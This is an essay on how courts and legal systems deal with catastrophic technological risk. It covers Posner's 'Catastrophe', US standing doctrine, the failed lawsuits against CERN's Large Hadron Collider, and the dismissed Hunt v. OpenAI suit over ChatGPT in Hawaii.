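# Can courts and legal systems handle catastrophic technological risk?

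## What courts can and cannot do about a technological danger

A catastrophic risk is a chance, often small or unknown, of harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of civilization or human extinction. Some of these risks are natural, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Others come from technologies, and the people who build and run those can be taken to court. Opponents of particle colliders, nuclear power, engineered organisms and advanced AI have all asked judges to intervene. How well a court can respond depends partly on the science and partly on which disputes it can hear, what it can order and who has to obey.

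In December 2022 the U.S. Congress passed an act that requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk. In a report from the research organisation RAND, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) use the term for incidents serious enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at a global scale, and keep "existential risk" for human extinction. A Senate bill lists emerging technologies among the sources of such threats, along with pandemics and nuclear war. The 2022 act covers study and planning, but it sets no safety limit for any technology that a citizen could ask a judge to enforce.

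In most lawsuits, an identifiable person has already suffered a loss, and the court decides who should bear it. A catastrophic risk involves future harm that would fall on everyone, so no plaintiff has more at stake than anyone else. The harm may never have happened before, in which case the court has no accident record to consult. If it killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) examines attempts to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that a few critics feared would create a black hole and destroy the planet. Johnson observes that the obstacle to claiming damages after the Earth's destruction would be practical rather than legal.

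### Three points at which the law can act

Suppose water has begun to seep through the base of a privately owned dam above a village. The villagers could sue now to make the owner lower the reservoir. They could challenge the government office that licensed the dam. Or they could wait, and if the dam fails, the survivors could sue for their losses.

A court order to lower the reservoir would be an injunction, which requires someone to do something or stop doing it. Because a full trial can take years, the villagers would probably also ask for a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case is being decided. They would need to show that money paid later could not make up for the harm. That is easy to show where people may drown, but it is harder to convince the judge that the dam is likely enough to fail.

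In a few fields, judges issue orders against future harm every day. Johnson's examples are restraining orders in domestic violence cases and orders that protect trade secrets. Elsewhere, injunctions against a mere chance of injury are rare, and Johnson gives several reasons. In an ordinary injunction case, the facts are fairly plain and the law is in doubt. For example, an airport that extends its hours will certainly make more noise, and the court must decide whether the neighbours have a right to quiet. With the dam, the doubt is about what will happen, which judges have less practice deciding. The villagers' natural complaint is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, and negligence normally requires an injury. Someone who drives carelessly all day but hits nobody has not yet legally wronged anyone. American judges are also wary of injunctions because they restrict liberty. And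 people who fear an accident generally call an inspector or the police, so the question seldom reaches a judge.

In eastern Kentucky during the Second World War, a railway company sued to stop a coal company from removing the pillars of coal that held up its mine, fearing that the mountainside would slide onto the track. Each side called a similar number of experts. The trial judge refused the injunction because it would cost the coal company a great deal and a slide that killed people would require an improbable coincidence. In 1946 a federal appeals court reversed the ruling. It accepted that disaster was unlikely but held that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

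Johnson takes the case as proof that courts have the power to forbid conduct that endangers life, and that seems right. The case is a weaker guide to how judges will use that power, because everyone in the Kentucky courtroom knew that undermined mountains slide, and the order only made one company give up some coal. Read literally, "at whatever odds" would have required stopping the trains as well. In an 1892 New York case, the court refused to stop the blasting of bedrock next door to the plaintiff, even though it had already done considerable damage. The court reasoned that treating blasting as inherently unlawful would end all public improvements in the city, but it invited the plaintiff to return if more evidence accumulated. Waiting for more evidence is sensible when that evidence will be cracked walls, but it is little help against a danger that might not be firmly established until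 the catastrophe happens.

The villagers' complaint against the licensing office would go through judicial review, in which a court examines whether a government body acted lawfully and on adequate reasons. The judge would consider whether the office followed its statute, took account of the reports of seepage and gave coherent reasons, but would not normally decide whether the dam is safe. On technical matters judges often defer to the agency, accepting its judgment in place of their own. A villager who wins usually gets a fresh decision from the same office, which may license the dam again with better reasons.

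Opponents of the collider sued in an American court under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. Johnson points out that even a victory would only have paused the programme while officials wrote an environmental impact statement. The delay might have given opponents time to rally the public, but the judge would not have made the final decision.

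If the dam bursts, survivors can sue the owner under tort law, which requires people to pay for harm they wrongfully cause to others. In a negligence case, the survivors must show that the owner owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused their losses. Payment compensates them, and the threat of having to pay gives other dam owners a reason to fix leaks. That threat is weaker when the possible damage exceeds what the owner could pay, and it disappears if the disaster would leave no court to enforce payment.

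The injury requirement shapes which disputes reach judges. In *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) studied 559 US federal court opinions from 2006 to April 2026 in which AI played a part in the dispute. Starting from a scholar's list of the policy problems AI was expected to raise, they found no litigation under the heading of safety and certification. Intellectual property and consumer protection cases were far more common. They also compared the opinions with a public database of AI incidents. The category for system safety, failures and limitations held 26% of the incidents but had no clear counterpart in the opinions. Their explanation is that risk alone rarely supports a claim, which leaves courts largely reactive. The sample omits state courts and disputes that ended without a written opinion, but the absence of safety cases is what one would expect from the injury requirement.

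### Courts beside legislatures and agencies

A legislature that hears about a leaking dam can call any witness it chooses, write a rule for every dam in the country, vote money for repairs, or do nothing. An agency can send engineers to inspect the dam, and can tighten its standards the next year if the first version fails. A court can consider the dam only after somebody sues. It then works mainly from the evidence the parties present, and if the case is properly before it, it must rule for one side or the other even when that evidence is thin. Its judgment binds mainly those parties, so the owner of an identical dam elsewhere is under no order, though a higher court's reasoning becomes a precedent that lower courts must follow in similar cases.

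In return for these restrictions, courts can give a reasoned answer to a small group with an unpopular worry about a popular technology, provided that they agree to hear its case. Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, defined adjudication by how people take part in it: they are guaranteed an opportunity to present proofs and reasoned arguments. A judge therefore has a duty to listen to counsel, whereas a voter has no duty to listen to a campaign speech. Because the parties take part through reasoned argument, people also expect a judge to defend a ruling on general grounds, which they do not ask of a bargain or an election result.

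In the United States, the requirements for bringing a suit depend on the court. Federal courts hear the cases that the Constitution and Congress assign to them, chiefly disputes under federal law, disputes that involve the federal government, and larger disputes between citizens of different states. The Constitution also limits them to actual "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court has interpreted those words to require standing, which means that a person who sues must have a personal stake, such as an actual or imminent injury that the court can remedy. A federal judge who finds no standing dismisses the suit without deciding the substance of the dispute.

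State courts handle most other litigation, including most claims for negligence and for public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as health or safety. The federal rule of standing does not bind state courts, and some states let more people sue. Each state's highest court makes the final decision on that state's law, and the US Supreme Court does so on federal law. The villagers would probably sue the owner in a state court and take a complaint about a federal licence to a federal court. Plaintiffs who sued in 2026 to halt AI development relied on state law.

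### The argument over capacity

Whether a judge can do any good is a separate question from whether a case gets a hearing, and legal scholars were debating it long before anyone sued over a collider. The usual starting point is Fuller's essay, which circulated in draft for decades before it was published. Fuller argued that some tasks are "polycentric", meaning that each part of the decision changes the right answer for every other part. For example, suppose two museums must share a bequest of paintings equally. If one museum gets the Renoir, it may want the Cézanne less and another picture more, so there is no single issue for the lawyers to argue. Fuller compared such problems to a spider web, where pulling one strand redistributes the tension throughout, and pulling twice as hard produces a different pattern of tension, especially if a strand snaps.

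Fuller's main point was that a court asked to set the price of aluminium could not know whom to hear until it knew what it was going to decide. A rise of three cents and a rise of four would have different repercussions for steel, plastics and wood, and would perhaps affect different people. The number of people affected also matters.

Fuller's most useful example for safety law is a railway crossing. A court finds a railway negligent because it built no underpass where an accident happened, though nothing distinguishes that crossing from the others on the line. Building underpasses at all of them might kill more people, through blasting accidents for instance, than now die despite the warning signs. In that case, a seemingly simple ruling between two parties would set a bad policy for the whole line because of facts that neither party had reason to raise. Fuller thought that nearly every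 case has hidden polycentric elements like these, and that cases differ only in degree. For heavily polycentric problems, he considered only managerial direction and contract suitable.

Some technological dangers raise much more tangled questions for courts than others. Whether a collider can create a lasting black hole is a question with one answer, and two sides can argue it in the ordinary way. The difficulty for a judge is the physics. An order to shut a nuclear power station is more tangled because the consequences depend on which fuel replaces nuclear power. An order against a single AI developer is even more tangled because the developer's rivals, some of them in other countries, are not parties to the case and may take over the work.

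Horowitz (1977), in *The Courts and Social Policy*, developed this line of thought by studying how American courts had handled schools, policing and urban programmes. He wrote that "the very notion of planning is alien to adjudication." Howard (1978), in *Review of "The Courts and Social Policy," by Donald L. Horowitz*, lists the five features of adjudication on which the book's argument rests: judges think in terms of rights and remedies, proceed piecemeal, cannot choose when to act, are badly placed to establish general facts about how people behave, and have no routine way of checking how a policy turned out.

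In one of the book's four case studies, a federal court set out to remedy racial discrimination in the schools of Washington, D.C. It first aimed to equalise all educational resources, then narrowed this by stages to equal spending per pupil on teachers' salaries, on the unproven premise that such spending improves pupils' performance. Officials met this target by moving special-subject teachers from school to school, and lost sight of its purpose. If a judge ordered a technology company to meet a measurable safety standard, the company could likewise meet it while neglecting the safety it was meant to ensure.

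Howard thought Horowitz's book important but its evidence one-sided. Horowitz had picked failures and left out state courts and successful judicial innovations. More seriously, he had not held legislatures and agencies to the same scrutiny. Research on organisations of every kind had found the same muddled goals and unforeseen consequences, so his case studies could not show that courts were worse. Howard added that Horowitz undervalued courts' ability to proceed by trial and error when the principles are still unclear. Fuller had similarly argued that judges who read precedents flexibly can adjust the law as hidden complications emerge in later cases. This is a fair defence of courts for most technologies, but it is much weaker for catastrophic risks, because people may not survive an error to learn from it.

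The legal scholar Neil Komesar turned the demand for comparison into a general theory. In *In Search of a General Approach to Legal Analysis*, Komesar (1981) argued that every legal decision involves a choice among imperfect institutions, so proving that one is defective settles nothing until the others have been examined. His main target was the economic analysis of law associated with Richard Posner, the scholar and judge who later argued that the law is unprepared for catastrophic risk. In Komesar's view, that school recognized the failings of markets but paid too little attention to how the strengths and weaknesses of other institutions vary by setting.

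*Comparative Institutional Analysis and a New Legal Realism* (Shaffer, 2013) summarises Komesar's later books, which trace the imperfections of markets, legislatures and courts to who takes part and how difficult or expensive it is to do so. Markets favour the better informed, and legislatures respond to organised groups. Litigation is slow and expensive, which favours those with money, and courts can hear only a fraction of the possible claims. A small group can control a decision, but a majority can also ignore the harm that its choices do to a few people.

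This way of thinking does not automatically favor courts in cases of catastrophic risk, because the bias that weakens the legislature's response can weaken the court's too. A developer has a large and immediate interest in going ahead, while the danger is spread thinly over everyone, including people not yet born, so lobbying tends to favor the developer. The same thin spread gives each individual little reason to pay for a lawsuit and makes a personal stake hard to prove.

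Shaffer warns that the comparison is empty unless somebody studies how the institutions behave in practice. For some technologies, there is almost no regulator to compare with the courts. Johnson notes that there was no worldwide safety agency for particle accelerators whose rules the collider could have broken. Yu and Hutson describe AI as spreading quickly in the United States under limited federal regulation, with courts applying older doctrines case by case. An expert regulator with inspectors and enforceable standards might well do better than a judge at either task, but where no such regulator exists, a plaintiff is asking the judge to improve on whatever the developer would decide alone.

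## Richard Posner's argument that the law is unprepared

To improve on a developer's decision, a judge has to understand what the developer is doing. Richard Posner argued in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) that too few judges and lawyers could. Posner was then a judge on the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, and had been its chief judge from 1993 to 2000, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Richard A. Posner*. He was also a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, which studies the incentives that legal rules create and asks whether their benefits exceed their costs. He usually thought better of judges' work than he did in *Catastrophe*, and had argued since the 1970s that judge-made law, particularly tort law, was largely efficient.

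Most of the book covers four dangers: an asteroid strike, an accident in a particle accelerator, abrupt climate change and an attack with an engineered disease. Superintelligent machines get much less space. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007) lists them among the threats that Posner set aside because they would need decades of further scientific advance. Posner thought the main obstacle to a computer with the abilities of a human brain was software. In *Anti-Prognostication*, Stone (2005) replied that Posner might be overestimating how hard that software would be to write, and Stone's view now looks more likely to be right.

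### Why the law contributes so little

Posner's argument starts with how fast science is advancing. In the book's second chapter, *Why so little is being done about the catastrophic risks*, he treats job growth as an indication of that speed. Between 1980 and 2000, scientific and engineering employment in the United States grew by an average of 4.9 percent a year, more than four times as fast as employment overall. A growing workforce produces dangerous knowledge as well as useful knowledge, sometimes by accident. In one of Posner's examples, Australian biologists trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice instead created a lethal virus. Microbiologists at St. Louis University later made an even deadlier one. Both teams published their findings, and Posner feared that terrorists could apply the same method to a human virus.

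The number of scientists is a rough measure of danger, since scientists also develop vaccines and track asteroids. Posner accepts that the benefits and dangers of scientific training are hard to separate, because a country that trains biochemists to defend against engineered diseases also has more people who know how to create such diseases. He finds "modest comfort" in the trend because, if the danger is growing, it is smaller now than it will be in several decades, so there is still time to prepare.

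Posner did not want to leave preparing for catastrophes to scientists. In 2000, Brookhaven National Laboratory started up a collider that a few people feared might create a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that could convert the matter around it, and eventually the whole Earth, into a small dense ball. The laboratory chose the four physicists who reviewed the danger. Posner objected that all four had a professional interest in the collider's success. They dismissed the disaster as fiction but hoped the collider would produce a strangelet they could study.

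Parson criticised much of the book but thought a lawyer's perspective was useful here. Parson agreed with Posner that there is self-interest in some scientists' presumption that a free society must leave research entirely alone, whatever the consequences. But Posner was wrong to apply the same suspicion to climate change, where he repeated the charge that scientists exaggerate the danger to attract research money. Parson points out that they have the opposite incentive, because a programme to cut emissions would direct new money to energy technology. A climate scientist who wanted a bigger grant should therefore say that the danger was still too uncertain to justify action. A conflict of interest is a good reason for outside review, but it does not show which side is wrong.

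Posner did not expect voters to press for better controls either. In a talk about the book, summarized in Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005), he blamed an "imagination cost", meaning that most people find these hazards too weird to take seriously until they see something like them happen. Politicians also struggle with small probabilities, and Posner doubted that a chance of one in many millions would persuade them to stop funding particle physics, which then received about $750 million a year in federal money.

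In Posner's view, the law was doing very little about catastrophic risk. He partly excused economists because they had written a good deal about global warming. He suspected that lawyers might even be making a catastrophe more likely by exaggerating how much strong measures against terrorism would harm civil liberties. He attributed much of the failure to a difference in culture between scientists, who pursue knowledge, and lawyers, who need a decision and owe their loyalty to a client. Lawyers coach expert witnesses to help their side win, and few have learned enough science at law school to be comfortable with it.

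Posner was still making this complaint from the bench nine years later. *Posner v. Scalia Round XIX* (Blackman, 2013) reproduces part of an opinion in which Posner corrected a claim about what had happened to a plaintiff whose medication was interrupted. The claim had no support in the record, but the plaintiff's brief repeated it and the defendants largely ignored it. Posner attributed the lapse to a "widespread, and increasingly troublesome, discomfort" with science among lawyers and judges. Someone without laboratory training could have caught the mistake by asking what evidence there was that the interruption had caused the harm.

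Discomfort with science explains only part of the law's weakness. Even a federal judge with a doctorate in physics would have to apply the rules on standing and injury, which keep many disputes about future catastrophes out of court. Posner's diagnosis applies better to cases that satisfy those rules, and to the lawyers who draft statutes and advise agencies.

### How much science a lawyer needs

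At the start of the fourth chapter, *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, Posner writes that the legal system cannot deal effectively with difficult scientific questions unless more lawyers and judges, though not all, are "comfortable" with such questions. They don't need to know the answers or be able to reason as scientists do. His model is antitrust, the law against monopolies and price-fixing. Few antitrust lawyers are economists, but they know some economics, work with economists and understand that economics decides many of their cases. Posner thinks this lets them run an economically sophisticated body of law "not perfectly but satisfactorily".

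In a collider case, a judge who met this standard would know the difference between a best estimate of a probability and an upper limit on it, notice if the experts' reassurance depended on an untested assumption, and ask who had picked the experts. The judge would not try to check the physicists' equations.

Posner concedes one weakness in the comparison, because lawyers get comfortable with economics more easily than with the natural sciences. Economics matters in so many fields of law that American law schools teach it in ordinary courses on torts, antitrust, securities, environmental law and bankruptcy, and students can hardly avoid it. Physics and virology have no such place in the curriculum, so lawyers would have to make a special effort to learn them.

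Antitrust cases differ from catastrophic risk cases in other ways that Posner's concession does not cover. Antitrust lawyers can reuse what they learn, because one merger raises much the same economic questions as the next. A judge who had mastered accelerator physics for one case would have to learn a new field for a case about an engineered virus, and might never see another case of either kind. Economics also supplies much of antitrust law's purpose, because it helps define what counts as harm to competition. Physics can help a judge estimate the chance that a collider will produce a strangelet, but it cannot settle how much danger people should accept for the sake of knowledge. Parson thinks this is the real question about the collider, and that people will answer it from deep moral and spiritual commitments about the kind of society they want.

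The book is a fair test of the standard, because few lawyers have been as comfortable in other fields as Posner. He was right about the main point on climate change, that public controversy hid a strong scientific consensus. His informal survey of the literature found 53 papers on the consensus side and only 2 that were even mildly sceptical. He also understood that uncertainty about the climate usually strengthens the case for action, because it makes very bad outcomes more likely as well as very mild ones. But Parson found that Posner had understated US spending on climate change by leaving out about $3 billion for technology, and that an arithmetic error had made one of his probabilities wrong by a factor of ten.

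Baruch Fischhoff, who studies how people judge risks, also found in *Thinking about the indeterminate* (2005) that Posner's account of that research often did not match his own reading of it. Posner seemed to give the same weight to sources of very different quality. Fischhoff suggested that people writing outside their own field should at least say what kind of evidence they are citing, from statistical summaries of all the research on a question down to partisan polemics. He added, kindly, that Posner may have attempted the humanly impossible by trying to understand another field fully without an apprenticeship in it.

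A well-read lawyer can find the scientific consensus and spot a conflict of interest. Telling strong evidence from weak in an unfamiliar field is harder, and opposing experts in a lawsuit are likely to disagree about which evidence is strong. Posner's standard partly allows for this by having lawyers work with specialists, but much then depends on who chooses them.

### What Posner proposed and what he only considered

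The philosopher Peter Singer wrote, in a review of *Catastrophe* excerpted by The Complete Review, that Posner's recommendations "seem calculated to parcel out irritation to everyone." Posner pressed some of them harder than others. Stone notes that he offered his suggestions as hypotheticals for discussion, and reviewers sometimes reported an idea as a recommendation when he had only considered it.

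**Scientific training for lawyers.** Posner says that the legal system cannot cope unless lawyers have scientific training. He suggests, more tentatively, that law schools could require students to show proficiency in one natural science. Stone found this odd, given that Posner had argued in 1999 for shortening law school to two years, and complained that Posner had not weighed the costs of longer training. Law schools could avoid the extra time by requiring the science before admission. A harder problem is that students would need more expertise in a science than antitrust lawyers have in economics, and it would still cover only one field.

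Posner describes a science court without a jury, whose judges would each have some education in a physical science and would volunteer for its cases. The judge would sit at a round table with scientists selected by a neutral procedure and discuss the scientific issues with them, instead of listening to lawyers question each side's witnesses. Posner considered this idea but may not have endorsed it. Stone, who complained that "expert witnesses are bought and sold", liked the idea and presents it as something Posner advocates. But Peter (2005), in *Catastrophe*, a review on the Bayesian Investor Blog, calls Posner's comments "ambivalent" and quotes his doubt about the nearest existing model, the specialist court for patent appeals. Posner thought that court had "not yielded convincing evidence" that it did better than the general courts it replaced.

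Fischhoff adds a cynic's warning that scientists naturally favour courts in which they judge their own disputes by their own methods. Such courts would bring back the self-policing that Posner wanted to end. Posner's version partly guards against this because scientists only advise the judge, who makes the decision.

Posner argues for a centre that would bring several disciplines together to assess catastrophic risks and plan responses to them. In *Catastrophe*, a review in the *Natural Resources Journal*, St. Cyr (2006) welcomed the centre as a link between researchers and practitioners. Peter thought it came closest of all the proposals to correcting bad incentives, because the staff would have to persuade people that the risks were real to justify their jobs. The same incentive could lead them to exaggerate, and a judge reading their reports would need to remember that.

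St. Cyr lists mandatory congressional review of future hazardous projects among the measures that Posner thought could help. Posner was more definite about Brookhaven's collider, which the laboratory hoped to upgrade by 2010. He wanted the upgrade postponed so that physicists could study the danger further, and he hoped for "a careful cost-benefit analysis by neutral experts" before anyone decided on the funding. Mandatory review could change what courts do more than the other measures could. If a statute required such a review, opponents could ask a judge to enforce the requirement, and the judge would not have to decide whether the collider was safe.

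Posner endorses a tax on greenhouse gas emissions. He reasons that people cannot quickly give up fossil fuels, so at first the tax would change their behaviour little and do little economic damage. Over a few decades, though, it would reward companies that developed cheaper clean energy or ways of capturing carbon. Parson agrees with the general idea but thinks the argument adds little to the debate, because Posner does not say how large the tax should be or how governments should phase it in, and ignores a large literature on what cutting emissions costs.

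**International agencies.** Posner also calls for an international environmental protection agency, linked to the United Nations, to enforce treaty standards. For engineered diseases, he writes that "an agency is needed" to secure laboratories, keep dangerous people away from lethal organisms and the relevant training, and regulate the publication of risky research. He suggests placing it within the World Health Organization or perhaps Interpol. Parson praised Posner's support for powerful international bodies, especially coming from a prominent conservative. Stone doubted that the United States would obey an agency that could not punish it, and had more hope for California's emissions rules, because carmakers might prefer to build every car to the strictest standard in a large market.

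According to Stone, Posner considered a broad restriction on foreign students' study of science but endorsed only the existing limits on access to the most lethal organisms and toxins, which he thought were sufficient. He rejected a complete ban because students would go to universities in other countries, and because it could damage foreign relations and weaken American universities. Reviewers have often simplified this part of the book. The Complete Review lists a "restriction on advanced study of science by foreigners" among Posner's ideas, and the summary of WBUR's radio programme *Preparing for Catastrophe* (2005) describes him as open to restricting what foreign students can study.

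Posner treats civil liberties as a balance between freedom and security in which neither has automatic priority. He writes that these liberties are wider than ever before and that "there must be some room for curtailing" them without causing a political catastrophe. He regarded the Patriot Act, which expanded police and surveillance powers after the September 2001 attacks, as mild compared with the measures of the 1950s Red Scare. His position on harsher steps is less clear. According to Stone, he supported longer prison sentences for terrorists and the possibility of reprisals against their families, on the theory that relatives would then have a reason to stop an attack. WBUR describes him as "open to" torture, which is weaker than recommending it.

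Parson thought that Posner might be right that some limits were needed, and that civil libertarians overlooked how severely a government would restrict freedom after a catastrophic attack. He still found the argument one-sided, because it treated the loss of liberty as minor and did not count it. If the loss is larger than Posner allowed, his case against the legal profession is weaker, since the lawyers who objected were doing their job.

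### Objections to the method and to the state

Posner judges responses mainly by cost-benefit analysis, which compares the cost of a precaution with the losses it would probably prevent. When nobody knows how likely a disaster is, he divides what governments spend each year on preventing it by the loss it would cause. This gives the yearly probability at which that spending would make sense. If the real probability seems much higher, governments should spend more.

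The method works best for asteroids. When Posner wrote, the world was spending about $4 million a year on the threat. He supposed that a strike could kill 1.5 billion people and valued each life at $2 million, which makes the loss $3 quadrillion. Spending $4 million a year would be the right amount only if the yearly chance of such a strike was about one in 800 million. A British task force had estimated it at one in 250,000. Parson accepts the conclusion that governments should do more, but notes that the calculation does not show what they should do. Governments should spend nothing if no available measure could lower the risk.

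For engineered diseases, the same calculation gives a yearly probability of two in a million, which Posner and Parson both considered far too low. The main responses are stronger police powers and controls on research, and the freedom they take away is hard to price. Posner therefore dropped the framework and relied on other arguments. Parson thought he was right to drop it, but said that this undermined Posner's claim to have one method for all four risks and left only "a sketch so rough as to be nearly useless".

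Fischhoff thought the weakest part of Posner's argument was an earlier step. He asked how Posner could tell which risks society neglects and which get too much attention when nobody knows how large the risks are. The question has a reasonable answer for asteroids, because astronomers can track them and scientists can study the results of past impacts, but there is no such record for strangelets. Fischhoff still found Posner's economics useful as a disciplined way to frame questions, such as how much weight to give to future lives.

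The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling was less forgiving, describing Posner's book as a very fine book and a very disappointing one between the same covers in the abstract of her review, which appears in the Center for Effective Government's *Cost-benefit has its limits* (2005). In her view, Posner shows that unknowable probabilities, incalculable benefits and disagreement about the importance of the future make ordinary cost-benefit analysis unreliable, but he keeps using it and tries to fix its flaws. His collider calculation is the clearest example, because a modest change in one uncertain number reverses the result. If Heinzerling is right, even a judge with all the training Posner recommends would lack the figures needed to apply his method.

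Libertarians objected that most of the remedies would give more power to the state, which they regard as the greatest danger. By one count, governments killed at least 170 million of their own people in the twentieth century, and wars killed many more. The Brookhaven collider belongs to the US Department of Energy, and Posner admitted that private investors would have little reason to build such a machine. On this view, the government could remove the danger if it stopped funding the collider.

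The objection is strongest for dangers that governments create, where courts can use judicial review to make officials justify a hazardous project. It is weaker for an asteroid or a virus from a private laboratory. Some libertarians expect private donors to organise a defence against asteroids, but hardly any had done so when Posner wrote.

Parson's narrower worry about the state was that advocates of security had not shown that the public could trust them to respect civil liberties, and that part of any serious debate about which measures work would have to be secret. Parson saw no obvious way to design a process fair to both sides under those conditions. Better scientific education would not solve this problem, because a judge who understands virology still cannot assess evidence that security officials withhold.

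## Who may sue over a danger that threatens everyone

Before a US federal judge can assess any evidence about a dangerous technology, the plaintiff must meet the Supreme Court's three-part test for standing. The plaintiff must show an injury that is concrete, personal, and either already happening or imminent. The defendant's conduct must be a cause of that injury, and a ruling for the plaintiff must be likely to remedy it.

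A villager who lives below a leaking dam would probably have standing to sue. The water would hit the villager's own house, the owner controls the dam, and an order to lower the reservoir would reduce the danger. Standing is much harder to establish for someone who fears the end of the world. In 2013 the Supreme Court said that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". It has also accepted a "substantial risk", but a chance of one in many millions is hard to describe as either. If the project belongs to someone outside the court's jurisdiction, an order would achieve nothing. And if several developers are creating the same danger, stopping one may not make the plaintiff safer.

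Plaintiffs may be able to show a personal injury even when a danger threatens everyone. Federal courts turn away a "generalized grievance", such as a citizen's wish that the government would obey the law. A danger to everyone's life is different, because each person could lose their own. In its 2007 climate ruling, Massachusetts v. EPA, the Supreme Court said that a state's interest was no smaller because many others shared the risk. According to Tan's article in a Michigan law review, the US government still argued in the collider litigation that the plaintiff's injury was not personal, because the machine would have to destroy the entire world to affect him. On that reasoning, a project that endangered one town would be easier to challenge than one that endangered the planet. The judges who ruled on the collider did not adopt the argument.

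A low probability of harm is a more serious problem, and federal courts have treated it inconsistently. In 2006 an appeals court let the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenge a rule on methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The rule gave each person roughly a one in 200,000 chance of skin cancer, but the group had nearly half a million members, so at least two of them would probably fall ill. Three years later, in Summers v. Earth Island Institute, the Supreme Court refused to let environmental groups rely on the odds that some of their many members would be harmed, and required them to identify a member who would be. The legal scholar Bradford Mank's 2011 paper *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* examines what this meant for the pesticide ruling. Mank had already argued that courts should require only a "realistic threat" of harm.

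Even the more generous approach of 2006 would do little to help plaintiffs sue over a risk of human extinction. A one in 200,000 chance of extinction comes to 40,000 expected deaths among eight billion people, but by far the most likely number of deaths is zero. Adding plaintiffs would not make it more likely that at least one of them would be hurt, because extinction would kill all of them if it happened.

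### The suits against the collider

The Large Hadron Collider belongs to CERN, a laboratory run jointly by European states. It smashes beams of particles together at higher energies than any earlier machine, and some physicists thought it might produce microscopic black holes. They expected any such black hole to evaporate at once, but a few critics feared that one might last and grow. As Johnson explains, in the disaster scenarios a black hole could sit unnoticed inside the Earth for a long time, slowly gaining mass, so a successful start-up would not have proved the machine safe.

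In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, who had no lawyer, asked the federal court in Hawaii to stop the collider. Besides black holes, they feared it might produce strangelets, the particles that had worried critics of the Brookhaven collider. They also feared magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole, which they thought could start a runaway reaction. CERN's safety group had found no basis for concern about any new particles or forms of matter.

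The plaintiffs named CERN as a defendant, but their main targets were the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, which had helped pay for the collider. *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World* (2008), a legal commentary, describes this choice as deliberate, citing an interview in which one plaintiff said he did not know whether CERN would even appear. The plaintiffs claimed that the agencies had violated the National Environmental Policy Act by not studying the environmental effects first.

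That act applies only to "major Federal actions", and in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) Judge Helen Gillmor held that American involvement in the collider was too small to be one. The agencies had contributed $531 million, about 9 percent of the $5.84 billion construction cost, and earlier courts had found 10 percent too little. Gillmor did not count further money that the agencies had only budgeted for running the machine. The agencies also had almost no control over the project. The United States had agreed to help build 38 of roughly 1,890 magnets, and had a seat but no vote on CERN's council. Wagner and Sancho disputed this at the hearing but produced no written evidence.

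Gillmor therefore dismissed the case without deciding whether the plaintiffs had standing or whether the collider was safe. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but that Congress had not passed the act so that people could have that debate in federal court. She thought it belonged in the political process. *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World* points out that she ruled only that a federal court lacked jurisdiction on the basis the plaintiffs offered, which left open whether a state court might have had it.

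Wagner appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), a legal advocacy group, filed a brief for nuclear physicists, two of them Nobel laureates. The physicists had made an earlier submission, and they objected that the plaintiffs had presented it as support for the lawsuit. They also argued that the feared injury was speculative and that the collider would go ahead even if the United States withdrew its money.

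In August 2010 the appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason. The three judges held in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) that Wagner failed every part of the test for standing. An injury requires "some credible threat of harm", and he had at most alleged that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences". Even if he had shown an injury, American officials' failure to write an environmental statement would not have caused the destruction of the Earth, because CERN ran the collider. A ruling would not have helped him either, because he had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit, so it was not a party and could have carried on. The court marked the decision as unpublished, so it does not bind later judges.

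If physicists had found a real danger, Wagner could have used their work to show a credible threat. But even with perfect proof that the collider would destroy the planet, he would have lost this case, because CERN owned the machine and so he could not have shown causation or redress.

Nobody can judge whether a threat is credible without some view of the science. In their ruling on injury, the Ninth Circuit judges dealt with this point in a few sentences that did not mention the safety studies. They were very probably right about the collider, but a court that uses standing to reject a danger as speculative is making a scientific judgment without the expert testimony and cross-examination that a trial would provide.

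Opponents also failed in Europe. Johnson records that a Swiss court dismissed a suit because a treaty gives CERN immunity there, and that a German suit to make Germany use its CERN membership to oppose full-power operation also failed. Other critics went to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints against states under the European Convention on Human Rights. They asked for interim measures, the court's equivalent of a preliminary injunction. The court refused in August 2008 in a short e-mail that gave no reasons.

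Physics Today's *Courts weigh subatomic doomsday claims against CERN* (2008) noted in early September that neither the court in Strasbourg nor the one in Hawaii would hold up the collider's start. An electrical fault then damaged the collider before any particles had collided, and repairs delayed the first collisions by more than a year.

### The attempt to keep ChatGPT out of Hawaii

The same federal court in Hawaii considered a suit about AI in 2025. Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer who campaigns for AI safety, had spent two years trying to get safety bills through the state legislature. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt explained that he wanted OpenAI to pause in Hawaii only until it adopted safety measures that it had itself endorsed, including a promise to spend 20 percent of its computing resources on safety research.

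The judge dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025) for lack of standing, even though Hunt had advantages over the collider's opponents. OpenAI made the product, operated in Hawaii and was a party to the case. Hunt also did not need to identify a federal law that the company had broken, because he relied on state law, including public nuisance and product liability. He was in federal court only because he and OpenAI were citizens of different states.

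Hunt's complaint described experts' warnings about extreme risks, but the specific injuries it listed for Hawaii were mostly economic and cultural. It alleged that AI "could" disrupt professional jobs and tourism, and "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture and language. The judge italicized these verbs and concluded that the harms rested on a chain of possibilities and were too speculative. She also found them too general to be concrete, and saw nothing to suggest they would affect Hunt differently from any other resident.

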